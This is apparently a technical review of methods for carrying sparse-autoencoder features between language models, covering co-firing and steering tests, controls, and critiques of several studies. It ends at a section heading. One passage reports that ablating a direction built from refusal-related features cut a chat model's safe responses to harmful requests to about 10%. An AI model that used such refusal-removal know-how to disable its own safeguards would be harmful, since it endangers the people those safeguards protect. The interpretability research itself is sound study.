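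A co-firing test can score individual tokens or whole passages. Scoring every token is closest to what an SAE does. Scoring a passage requires a rule for combining its tokens, and each rule has its own bias. Averaging dilutes a feature that fires on a single word. Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely in long passages. If errors are independent, a detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of tokens will do so at least once in 63% of 100-token passages. Sadeghi and Becker scored only the last token, which worked better than the maximum for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models. But truthfulness and sentiment are properties of a whole text, and scoring the last token may work poorly for a feature that fires on one word early in a sentence.

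In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed the size of the effect by using one SAE feature to detect backtracking, which they define as revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. They first scored each document by the feature's highest activation on any token, and set the cut-off so that at most 5% of ordinary background documents exceeded it. Then they averaged the activations within 128-token chunks, used the highest chunk average as the score, and reset the cut-off by the same rule. The share of backtracking passages detected fell by 31 percentage points, but the share of decoys correctly rejected rose by 24 points.

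When the two models use different tokenizers, token-level co-firing also needs a rule for carrying labels from the source's tokens to the target's. The natural rule is to mark a target token as positive if it overlaps in the text with a source token on which the feature fired. This can understate the agreement. Suppose the source's tokenizer keeps "mushroom" as one token and the target's splits it into "mush" and "room". At "mush", the target hasn't yet processed "room", so the carried direction will rightly score low there, but the test counts a miss. Taking the highest score within each word, or scoring only its last token, fixes this.

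The choice of negatives probably matters most. Suppose a source feature fires on mushrooms, but the carried direction responds equally to all food. If the negatives are random text and 2% of them mention food, the AUROC is 0.98 + 0.02/2 = 0.99, but it falls to 0.5 if all the negatives are about other foods. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a random sample of negatives is almost always easy to tell apart from the positives.

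Wu and colleagues built harder negatives from words with several meanings. For a concept such as river banks, a hard negative would be a passage about a savings bank. Even so, a classifier that only counted words reached an average AUROC of 0.914 in their benchmark, not far below the best method's 0.942. They attribute the classifier's high score to statistical quirks of text written by language models. A classifier can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.9 on such texts without representing the concept.

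Wang and colleagues separated a concept from its usual vocabulary more directly. They had a language model write two variants of each passage with backtracking, one that kept the backtracking but dropped cue words such as "wait", and one that kept the cue words but had no backtracking. A feature from an SAE trained on averaged chunks of text detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while features from two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%. The comparison put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose the words to remove partly by looking at what activated those SAEs.

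In a co-firing test, both models should read the rewritten passages. If the source feature really responds to the word "wait", a faithfully carried direction will too. A direction that detected backtracking without the word would be a better detector of backtracking, but it would be a different feature.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so multiplying them all by 1,000 doesn't change it. In the ten-sentence example, subtracting 2 from every score would stop the feature from ever firing but leave its AUROC at 1.0. A high AUROC shows that the carried direction contains the right information, but anyone using the direction as a monitor still has to set a new threshold in the target model.

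Near its upper limit, AUROC also hides large losses. Sadeghi and Becker address this by converting it to $d'$, the distance between the average scores of positives and negatives, measured in standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.66. Losing a third of that distance lowers the AUROC only to about 0.895, which still keeps 84% of its margin over chance.

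The biggest omission for practical use is how rare the feature is. AUROC compares one positive with one negative at a time, so it is the same whether positives make up half of the text or a thousandth of it. Suppose a feature fires once in 1,000 tokens, and a carried detector catches 80% of the firings but also raises a false alarm on 15% of the other tokens. In 1,000 tokens, it gives on average 0.8 correct alarms and about 150 false ones:

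$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.80}{0.001 \times 0.80 + 0.999 \times 0.15} \approx 0.005$$

Only about 0.5% of this detector's alarms are correct, even though it would have a high AUROC, about 0.91, if its scores were normally distributed. With such scores, raising its threshold until half of its alarms were correct would leave it catching fewer than 1% of the firings it is meant to detect.

Wu and colleagues measured this loss by adding 3,600 negatives for each concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that are flagged. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, average F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.74 for the best method and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the SAE features. These figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers picked the threshold that gave the highest F1 in each setting.

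Setting a threshold for a rare feature takes a lot of background text. Wang and colleagues used 208 documents, which is enough to aim for a false-alarm rate of 5% but far too few for 0.1%. At that lower rate, one would expect only 0.2 false alarms in the whole sample.

### The steering test

A co-firing result can't replace a steering result, because the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best steers the model. In an extreme case, Sadeghi and Becker found that the plain difference between Gemma-3-12B-it's average activations for true and false answers had an AUROC of only 0.596 as a detector, yet adding it to the model's activations still made the model favor true answers.

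To steer, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ at one layer of the target model with

$$h' = h + a\,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{d_B}{\lVert d_B \rVert}$$

where $d_B$ is the carried decoder direction and $a$ is the dose, expressed as a fraction of the activation's own length. Dividing $d_B$ by its length removes whatever stretching or shrinking the map did.

Other studies set the steering strength differently. Wang and colleagues add a vector of fixed length, between 1 and 10 in their basic tests, and Wu and colleagues multiply a steering factor by the direction's highest observed score. A fixed length works only within one model, because activations differ so much in scale between models.

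A carried feature has to be tested at the layer the map was fitted for, and the choice of layer affects steering much more than detection. In LLaMA, the AUROC for truthfulness was 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. But adding the native direction at layer 10 raised the true answer's log-likelihood by 0.455 relative to the best false answer, compared with 0.011 at layer 28. The two layers had somewhat different side effects, so the comparison isn't exact, but a fortyfold difference leaves little doubt that the layer matters for steering. A carried feature may therefore fail to steer just because it was mapped to the wrong layer.

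The effect of steering also depends on which tokens the direction is added to. Wang and colleagues add it at every token of the prompt and the continuation. Sadeghi and Becker start at the last token of the prompt, so the model processes the rest of the question without it. The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. When Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the truthfulness prompts and changed a space to a line break, the effect of Gemma's native direction fell from 0.56 to 0.19, while the best detector's AUROC stayed at 0.968.

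In the ten-sentence example, steering with the carried direction (1, 1/3) adds a third of a unit of mushroom for every unit of food. At three units of food, it adds one unit of mushroom to the target's activation, as much as a sentence that mentions mushrooms would. The native direction adds no mushroom at any steering strength. The two directions would score about equally if the researcher measured only whether the output had more to do with food, so the researcher should also check whether it has more to do with mushrooms.

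### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Even a dose scaled to the activation's length isn't comparable across models. Sadeghi and Becker found that a dose of 0.1 disturbed Gemma's predictions about 100 times as much as they wanted to allow, so they cut its doses by a factor of ten. Two directions in one model can also do different amounts of damage at the same length.

They solve this by measuring the damage and holding it constant. They steer the model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its next-token predictions with and without steering. This divergence is zero if the predictions stay the same and grows as they change. They then compare all directions at the same small divergence, around 0.001 to 0.003, and estimate each direction's effect at that divergence from the nearest doses they tried.

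For small doses, the divergence grows with the square of the dose, while the effect on the concept grows roughly in proportion to the dose. Suppose that at one dose, direction P has an effect of 6 and a divergence of 0.001, and direction Q has an effect of 9 and a divergence of 0.004. Doubling P's dose raises its divergence to 0.004, the same as Q's, and its effect to about 12, so P is the better steering direction. This comparison controls only for damage to neutral text, and two directions with the same divergence on neutral text may do different amounts of damage on the prompts that matter.

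### Measuring the effect

The measure that takes the least compute uses the target's probabilities directly. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker gave the models the beginning of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured how far steering shifted the odds from negative words to positive ones. This measure needs no judge and detects small changes, but a shift in the odds doesn't show what the model would write. It also requires a list of words for each concept, which is impractical for thousands of SAE features.

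The alternative is to let the model write and have a judge, usually another language model, score the result. Wang and colleagues gave their judge a description of the feature, the prompt, and the continuations with and without steering. It scored two things from 0 to 100: whether the steered text had moved towards the concept ($C$, where 50 means no change) and how well it had stayed coherent ($H$). They combined them as

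$$s = C \left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right)$$

The formula penalises damage to the text only lightly. An unusable text completely dominated by the concept scores 70, more than a fully coherent text that has moved modestly towards it, with $C = 65$. Wu and colleagues use a stricter score. Their judge gives 0, 1 or 2 each for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

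Wang and colleagues call their judge blinded because it wasn't told which SAE a feature came from. But it was told which of the two texts was steered, which may bias it toward finding the concept it is looking for in that text. A test of carried features should present the two texts unlabeled and in random order, and mix in outputs from the control directions described below.

Choosing the steering strength can also inflate the score. Wang and colleagues tried at least five strengths for each feature and kept the highest score. If a useless direction got scores that varied randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of five would average about 62. Wu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the strength on half of the prompts and reporting the score on the other half.

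Reporting the effect at every dose is more informative, because the range that works can be narrow. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many doses, producing about 1.4 million texts. A judge sorted them into texts without the concept (under-steered), coherent texts with the concept (successful) and texts that no longer answered the prompt coherently (over-steered). The judge agreed well with human raters on a sample of 600 texts. As the dose increased, under-steering became steadily less common and over-steering more common, while the success rate rose and then fell. Overall, only 11 to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the method.

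The dose at which the effect peaked varied widely. For some concepts, a small increase in dose took steering from no effect to incoherent output. In two of the models, directions from trained probes needed about 20 times the dose of simple differences between averages. Comparing a carried and a native direction at a single dose could therefore measure one at its peak and the other far from it. It is fairer to compare their peaks or their whole dose-response curves.

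Fan and colleagues also left out cases in which the unsteered model already showed the concept, such as a formal tone in a summary of an academic paper. Otherwise, a direction with no effect would have counted as successful in those cases.

### Controls

Either test can give a positive result when the feature was not preserved, or a negative result when it was. Each control below addresses one cause of these errors.

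| Control | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of that size has this effect |
| Another feature carried through the same map | Anything that goes through the map fires or steers this way |
| Same feature, map fitted on shuffled pairs | The general shape of the target's activations is enough, without matching meanings |
| Native direction in the target | The target has no usable direction for the concept, or the texts and prompts can't reveal one |
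| Source feature steering its own model | The feature never steered in the first place |

Steering tests need random directions for comparison because steering in almost any direction can change a model's behavior. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, the native direction increased such admissions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for a random direction. They matched the random direction by side effect, which is fairer than matching only its length. Testing many random directions is also best, since any single one may happen to do well.

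A random direction is a weak control, because even a badly distorted feature usually ends up along the high-variance directions that maps carry best, and a random vector mostly doesn't. Other features carried through the same map are better controls because they share this advantage. They also take little extra work, since one map serves a whole dictionary. *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, for instance, used one ridge map for 45 features from Qwen, which gives each feature 44 possible controls. The researcher can then score every carried direction on the text where each source feature fires. Each direction should score highest on its own feature's text. The most useful comparisons are with features for related concepts that fire about as often.

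A control built from shuffled pairs tests the map itself, but what it can show depends on how the pairs are shuffled. Suppose the text mixes English, German and computer code. Shuffling all the pairs together also breaks the match between languages, so the real map could do better than the control just by sending German to German. If the researcher shuffles only within each language, the real map has to match something finer than language to do better.

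Carrying other features through the linear map is the closest equivalent to Sadeghi and Becker's shuffled-label baseline, which can't be used here because no labels define an SAE feature's direction.

The native direction shows how well any direction could be expected to do. For an SAE feature, the researcher can build one from the co-firing labels, by subtracting the target's average activation on text where the source feature is silent from its average on text where the feature fires. This has to use different text from the test. Sadeghi and Becker then express the carried direction's result as a share of the native one:

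$$\rho_{\text{probe}} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{carried}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{native}} - 0.5}, \qquad \rho_{\text{steer}} = \frac{\text{effect}_{\text{carried}}}{\text{effect}_{\text{native}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the carried direction does as well as the native one. The ratio can exceed 1 because the native direction is an estimate from limited text. The ratios become meaningless when the native direction barely works, so Sadeghi and Becker leave the first ratio undefined if the native AUROC is below 0.6. This excludes Gemma's plain difference for truthfulness.

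Finally, the source feature has to work in its own model before a failure in another can be attributed to the map, and many SAE features don't. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, steering Gemma with its own SAE features scored 0.165 out of 2 on average, compared with 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt. Choosing the features that detected the concept best didn't help. This control works better as a pass-or-fail check than as the denominator of a ratio, because models differ in how far steering moves them. At similar side effects, each model's own truthfulness directions shifted answers nearly twice as far in Qwen and Gemma as in LLaMA.

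## Models that differ only in their random seed

Features should be easiest to map between two models that differ only in their random seed. Such models have the same width and tokenizer, so their activations can be paired token by token. Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, tested this case at two scales in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*.

The smaller model is a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters, two layers and a width of 64. It takes sequences of three types of bracket and outputs, at every position, the current bracket, how many brackets are still open and whether the sequence is still valid. McCann trained five copies with identical, frozen input and output weights, and five more that shared no weights. The larger models are nine public versions of Pythia-70m, trained from different seeds on the Pile, a large text dataset. McCann trained an SAE on one seed at several points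 in the residual stream, then applied it to the other seeds' activations before and after aligning them with a Procrustes map. The table shows the lowest and highest results across those points.

| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, toy models with no shared weights | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Explained variance, Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
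| Average firing correlation, toy models with shared weights | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Average firing correlation, Pythia-70m | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a firing correlation above 0.5, Pythia-70m | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

### What restored reconstruction measures

Without the rotation, the SAE fails on most of Pythia's layers. We would expect a score of about −1 if the SAE's output varied as much as the real activations but was unrelated to them, because the two variances add in the error. With the rotation, the SAE works almost as well as on its own model. McCann concludes that SAE dictionaries are universal up to a rotation.

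The explained variance in the table compares the SAE's output with its input, the rotated activation. It doesn't compare the rotated activation with the source model's own activation for the same text, so it measures whether the rotated activations, as a group, resemble those the SAE was trained on.

In McCann's toy models, the SAE explained 94 to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations. McCann uses this baseline to show how badly transfer fails without a rotation, since even noise does better. But it also means that a rotation could match the average and covariance, pair every activation with the wrong text, and still score nearly as well as the fitted one. A rotation fitted on shuffled pairs would test this, but the paper doesn't report one.

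Because a rotation restored reconstruction, the two seeds' activation spaces must have nearly the same overall shape. A rotation can't stretch a space, so it would have failed if one seed's activations were spread evenly over many directions and the other's were concentrated in a few. The result doesn't establish whether a given direction has the same meaning in both spaces.

### Single features after the rotation

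McCann tested this more directly by running the same text through both models, applying one seed's SAE to both sets of activations, and correlating each feature's activations across tokens. On Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Because the correlation depends on both models reading the same text, this is good evidence that the rotation preserves some of the features' meaning. But even at the best layer, only about half of the features had a correlation above 0.5.

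For single features, the remaining difference is larger than the small residual McCann describes. A correlation of 0.44 means one set of activations linearly predicts only about 19% of the variance in the other. For comparison, Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between an Arabic-script feature and its counterpart in another one-layer model, although they picked that feature by hand and each model had its own SAE.

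The high explained variance doesn't contradict this, because strong directions dominate the score. If ten directions carried 95% of the variance, a reconstruction could lose 2,000 rarer features and still score 0.95.

The low correlations may be partly due to how little data the SAEs were trained on. McCann trained and evaluated the Pythia SAEs on only 65,536 tokens from the Pile (256 sequences of 256 tokens). These SAEs have eight times as many features as the model has dimensions (4,096). A feature that fires on one token in 1,000 would fire about 66 times in that sample, so some features may be too poorly trained to have a stable meaning even in their own model. Repeating the test with SAEs trained on far more text would show how much the rotation contributes to the low correlations.

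The toy models also appear to do the same task with different internal parts. McCann searched for a rotation and a reordering of components that would make the weights of two models agree. The largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix was still 0.26 to 0.30, compared with a target of 0.001 set in advance. McCann then measured how much removing each of ten components hurt one model and used the results to predict the damage in another. Predicted and actual damage had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69. McCann points out that different weights can produce the same activations up to a rotation. That explains the mismatch in weights, but the weak correlation suggests that the models also split the task differently among their components. A feature that fires on the same text in two models may therefore affect later layers differently.

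### Is the rotation uniformly random?

McCann also claims that the rotation between two seeds is indistinguishable from one drawn uniformly at random from all possible rotations (the Haar distribution). The first piece of evidence is the rotation's distance from the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged. For a rotation $R$ in $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

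The left side is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(R)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries of $R$. Each diagonal entry measures how strongly a coordinate of one model corresponds to the same-numbered coordinate of the other. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so with 512 dimensions the distance between the matrices should be about √1,024, or 32. The average over 56 fits on Pythia was 31.99.

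This is convincing evidence that the seeds don't share a coordinate system, but it depends on a single number. A map that shifted every coordinate by one place, moving the last to the front, would also have a trace of zero and a distance of exactly 32.

The second test uses the rotation's eigenvalues. A rotation in many dimensions consists of turns in separate planes, and the eigenvalues give the angles of those turns. In a random rotation of 512 dimensions, the angles are spread almost evenly around the circle. McCann pooled 28,672 angles from the 56 fits and compared them with the angles of simulated random rotations using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.0027 (p = 1.000).

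That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. The test's usual p-values assume independent data points, but the angles of a single rotation tend to be spread more evenly than independent draws. In the individual fits, the gap was 0.007 to 0.010. Independent samples of that size would typically differ by about 0.04, and the test would reject a match only above about 0.06. The shift by one place would also pass this test, because its angles are exactly evenly spaced. McCann separately rules out a reordering of coordinates as the explanation, because the nearest one is at a distance of 29.6 from the fitted rotation, about what one would expect for a random matrix.

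A bigger problem is that a poor fit can also make the map look random. Where the activations barely vary, or when there are too few sentences, a Procrustes map pairs directions more or less arbitrarily, and an arbitrary pairing usually won't line up with the coordinates.

For example, one of the seven points McCann tested on Pythia is before the first layer, where the activations are "extremely low-rank", meaning that they vary in only a few directions. Most of the rotation fitted there must therefore be poorly determined. Yet the eigenvalue results for the eight fits from this point fall in the same narrow range as those for the other 48. The test evidently can't show whether the data require a random-looking rotation or leave it undetermined.

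In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the paper, McCann asks for scrutiny of this claim in particular. A useful check would be to fit the rotation separately on two halves of the text, keep only the directions on which the fits agree, and test those directions for randomness. The answer matters more for theory than for transferring features between models, because a researcher can fit and use a rotation whether or not it is random.

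### Why do the decoder directions match?

McCann also compared separately trained SAEs from different seeds by pairing their decoder directions. In Pythia's intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93. The paper describes no rotation before this comparison. McCann suggests that reconstruction fails even though the decoder directions align because the encoder reads from a rotated frame.

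This explanation doesn't work if the bases are randomly rotated. An SAE's encoder and decoder both work in its own model's coordinates, because the decoder has to rebuild that model's activations. If one seed represents chemistry along a direction $d$, the other represents it along the rotated direction $Rd$. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between $d$ and a random rotation of it is almost always between -0.1 and 0.1. Choosing the best match among 4,096 random directions would raise the cosine only to about 0.16, far below 0.91.

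The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random decoder directions and didn't move far from them during training. Their decoders would then resemble each other whatever the models had learned. With 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, an SAE can rebuild activations quite well from directions that have barely moved, as long as enough features fire at once. The small amount of training text also makes it more plausible that the directions moved little. But McCann never states how the SAEs were initialised, so this explanation is a conjecture.

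A match of 0.91 between separate models is also surprising given results from other SAEs. Even for two SAEs trained on the same layer of one Pythia-160m model, EleutherAI found an average cosine of 0.72 among features that had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder direction, and 0.33 among the rest. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that dictionaries from different seeds match no better than random ones when reconstruction converges, and become similar only after much more training. In a small transformer trained on an arithmetic task, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while the average best cosine kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73.

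McCann could settle the question by giving each SAE its own random start and measuring how far its decoder directions move during training. McCann could also rotate one set of decoder directions and compare the two sets again. If features survive the rotation, the rotated directions should match the other seed's own directions, and the unrotated ones shouldn't. The published numbers suggest the opposite. If the unrotated directions really do match with a cosine of 0.91, and the rotation is random, the rotated directions can't match too. The high cosine therefore can't count as evidence that the seeds share features, and it may even mean that these SAEs are a poor tool for testing whether they do.

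### Steering without the rotation

McCann's steering tests used differences between average activations rather than SAE features. In the toy models with shared input and output weights, McCann computed three steering vectors on one model and added them unchanged to the four trained from other seeds. A vector that shifts the count of open brackets had almost the same effect in the other models, with a ratio of 1.02 at one dose. McCann attributes this to the shared output weights, which force the models to represent the count in the same direction. A vector that suppresses the "invalid" flag needed about four times the dose. A third vector, which strengthens the signal for closing brackets, had no effect on its own model at a low dose but lowered the others' accuracy by 0.183 on the cases it was meant to affect.

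On Pythia, whose seeds share no weights, McCann built vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, each from 20 sentences per class. These vectors changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the seed they came from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and says that such vectors steer the other models in the opposite direction. The Pythia measurements can't show that, because they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which doesn't show whether the predictions moved towards or away from the concept. A random rotation wouldn't be expected to cause an inversion either, because it would leave the vector nearly perpendicular to the right direction. Its effect on the concept should then be close to zero, with either sign equally likely.

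The paper doesn't report the obvious next experiment, which is to rotate the vectors before transferring them. Its abstract says that the rotation transfers steering vectors, and its list of predictions counts successful transfer after rotation as qualitatively confirmed, but the only evidence it cites is that transfer fails without the rotation. The post more accurately lists an improvement after rotation among the predictions that could prove the account wrong. McCann has shown that raw steering vectors don't transfer between models that differ only in their seed, but hasn't shown that rotated ones do.

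### Base and chat models keep their coordinates

McCann compared two checkpoints from one Pythia model's training, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. The coordinates had drifted but still largely corresponded. The rotation between the checkpoints had a distance of 16.81 from the identity, which corresponds to an average diagonal entry of 0.72, compared with about zero for separate seeds. Even so, an SAE moved between the checkpoints without the rotation had an explained variance of −0.86, and applying the rotation raised it only to 0.73. McCann considers this comparison, which covers a single pair of checkpoints at one layer, the most doubtful part of the study.

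A chat model is usually a base model trained further on instructions and conversations, so it starts with the base model's coordinates. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether it keeps them, using six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained SAEs on three layers of each base model, using 2 billion tokens of text, and applied them to the chat versions without a map. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models.

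Individual features were less stable. Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through both versions and selected the tokens, typically 13 to 17% of the total, where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. The result was between 0.1 and 0.5. Exactly 100 features fire on each token in these SAEs, so the two versions shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

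They call this feature drift, meaning that further training changes when existing features fire rather than creating new ones. The numbers probably overstate how common it is, because they come only from the tokens where the models differ most. Also, because exactly 100 features must fire, a small change can swap many weak features for others just below the cut-off.

Their study of refusals in Gemma-2-2B gives more direct evidence. They made one list for the base model and another for the chat model, each with the 64 features whose firing increased most from harmless to harmful instructions. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the decoder directions of the features on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing the combination built from the chat model's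 list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. Adding the first combination made the chat model refuse about half of harmless requests, and adding the second made it refuse fewer than 5%.

These features came from the base model's dictionary, so its decoder directions can still steer the chat model even when the features fire on different text. Part of the difference in firing may come from the prompts, since the base model received the instructions in a plainer format. The test also used combinations of up to 64 features, fitted to a known refusal direction, so it doesn't show that any one feature kept its effect. But it does show that a low co-firing score isn't always caused by a map. No map was used here, and the features' firing still changed because the model had learned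 to use them on different inputs.

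## Small and large models of one family

Developers often release a model in several sizes that share a tokenizer and much of their training text. Researchers can pair the activations of two such models token by token, as they can for models that differ only in their seed. But the larger model has more dimensions and more layers, so no rotation can map one activation space exactly onto the other. Reusing an SAE would also be most valuable here, because an SAE for the small model takes less compute to train.

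### Maps in both directions

Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps (linear maps with a constant offset) between the small and large models of three pairs: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B. In each pair they fixed a layer of the small model and chose the layer of the large model whose main directions of variation correlated best with it. They then trained an upward map $T_\uparrow$ and a downward map $T_\downarrow$ together on 180,000 samples of web text. For a token with activation $a$ in the small model and $b$ in the large one, they minimized

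$$\lVert T_\uparrow a - b \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow b - a \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow T_\uparrow a - a \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\uparrow T_\downarrow b - b \rVert^2$$

with each squared error averaged over coordinates. The last two terms reward the maps for undoing each other.

To test each map, one model processed the text up to the chosen layer, the map transformed its activations, and the other model used the result to finish the prediction. The table gives the average loss (the error in predicting the next token). Lower is better.

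| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the combined models perform close to the real ones and that the weaker model in each pair limits their performance. This fits GPT-2, where the small model's loss barely rises when the medium model finishes its predictions. But in the other two pairs, the combination is worse than either model alone. For Gemma, mapping from the small model to the large one adds 0.76 to the small model's loss, so the probability of the correct token falls by about half on average.

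Mapping the small model's activations into the large model's space and back raised the small model's loss by less than 1% in all three pairs. This is weak evidence that the models share features, because a map into a larger space can be reversible even if it sends every feature to a meaningless direction, and the training rewarded reversibility.

### A carried dictionary before further training

Chen and colleagues transfer a whole SAE by sending every decoder and encoder direction through the maps, using the rules described earlier, and adjusting both sets of offsets. The transferred SAE is exactly equivalent to mapping the large model's activation down, running the small model's SAE on it, and mapping the rebuilt activation back up.

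The next table compares each SAE in its own model with the carried version. "Added loss" is the increase in prediction error when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. In the last column, the large model's activations are mapped into the small model's space and back without an SAE in between.

| Pair | Explained variance, own model | Explained variance, carried | Added loss, own model | Added loss, carried | Added loss, maps only |
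|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The carried SAEs beat random ones but perform poorly compared with trained SAEs. Chen and colleagues partly explain this by noting that a carried SAE can read and write only as many dimensions as the small model has. In Gemma, that is 2,304 of the large model's 3,584. But this limit can't be the main cause in Pythia and GPT-2, because the maps alone have the same limit and add much less loss.

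A more likely cause is that the small model's SAE can't accurately reconstruct the activations that the downward map produces. Because the training rewarded reversibility, the downward map may store information about the large model in directions that the small model hardly uses. The upward map could recover that information, but an SAE trained on the small model's normal activations would discard it. Refitting the maps without the two reversibility terms and comparing the last two columns again would test this conjecture.

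As in McCann's experiments, even a good reconstruction score wouldn't establish that the features kept their meaning.

### What a head start in training implies

Chen and colleagues then used the carried SAE to initialize a new one for Pythia-160M. The new SAE needed 30 to 50% less computation to reach around 90% explained variance than an SAE with random initial weights. Fitting the maps took about 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly 1% of the 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> in a full training run for the large model's SAE.

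Starting from the small model's SAE saves compute overall only if that SAE already exists, because training it takes 8.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, more than the transfer saves. For small dictionaries, the maps alone take more compute than the transfer saves. The transfer also carries over dead features, which never fire, so the new SAE ends up with more of them.

The advantage also seems to shrink with more training. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of the form $L = A\,C^{-\beta}$, where $L$ is the reconstruction error and $C$ is the amount of computation. In Pythia, $\beta$ was 0.14 for the carried start and 0.16 for the random start. In GPT-2, the values were 0.10 and 0.15. The error starts lower with the carried start but falls more slowly, so the curves converge.

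This is only weak evidence about feature identity, because training can repair a bad feature or turn it into a different one. Suppose the maps turned a feature for chemistry into a mixture of chemistry and medicine. The mixture would still be a better starting point than a random direction, since it lies among directions the target model uses. Training could then move it to chemistry, medicine or something else, and the final reconstruction score would be good in every case.

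A random start is also a weak baseline. A fairer baseline would start from the same SAE, transferred through maps fitted on shuffled pairs of activations. If that start reduced computation nearly as much, shared features would explain little of the reduction.

In the one result Chen and colleagues report about single features, decoder directions moved less during training when they were carried over from the source than when they started at random, even with dead features excluded. Many carried directions therefore lie near a solution that works in the target. But SAEs trained twice on the same layer show that there can be many such solutions, and a direction can stay nearly still while its encoder learns to fire on different text. To test identity, a researcher would have to compare where each feature fires in the source, in the target before training, and in the target after training.

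### Do the features fire on the same text?

Chen and colleagues tested firing indirectly, by using carried features to classify texts. In Pythia-70M, they picked the features whose average activation differed most between two classes of text and trained a classifier on between one and 50 of them. They then applied the classifier unchanged to Pythia-160M through the downward map. It did better than randomly chosen features on most of the eight datasets, but not on the programming code and language identification datasets. When they retrained the classifier on the same carried features, its average accuracy nearly matched that of a classifier using features from the large model's own SAE.

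The features therefore still carried the needed information, but their scale or threshold had changed. A classifier that uses 50 features can also give them new weights, so its success doesn't show that each feature kept its meaning. The single-feature classifiers come closest to testing co-firing.

For individual features, they used the combined measure of firing and effect that Bricken and colleagues had applied to one-layer models, which multiplies how strongly a feature fires by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next. If a feature fires at strength 2 and raises the next token's score by 0.5 per unit, for example, its contribution is 1. They then correlated the contributions of the source feature and its carried version over many tokens:

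$$\text{corr}_t\big(f_i(a_t)\, v_{i,\,t+1},\; f'_i(b_t)\, v'_{i,\,t+1}\big)$$

Here $f_i$ and $f'_i$ are the activations of the two versions, and $v$ and $v'$ are their logit weights. A high correlation requires the versions to agree in both firing and direct effect, so a low correlation doesn't show which of the two has changed. The logit weights also leave out what later layers do to a feature, which matters here because the chosen layers are near the middle of the Pythia and GPT-2 models.

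Most features scored far above features carried through a random map, but some had correlations near zero and a few seemed to have flipped sign. Since activations are never negative, a flipped sign probably means that the carried feature lowers the score of tokens that the original raises. Chen and colleagues published these results only as histograms, without giving an average or the share of features above a threshold.

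### Structural and semantic features

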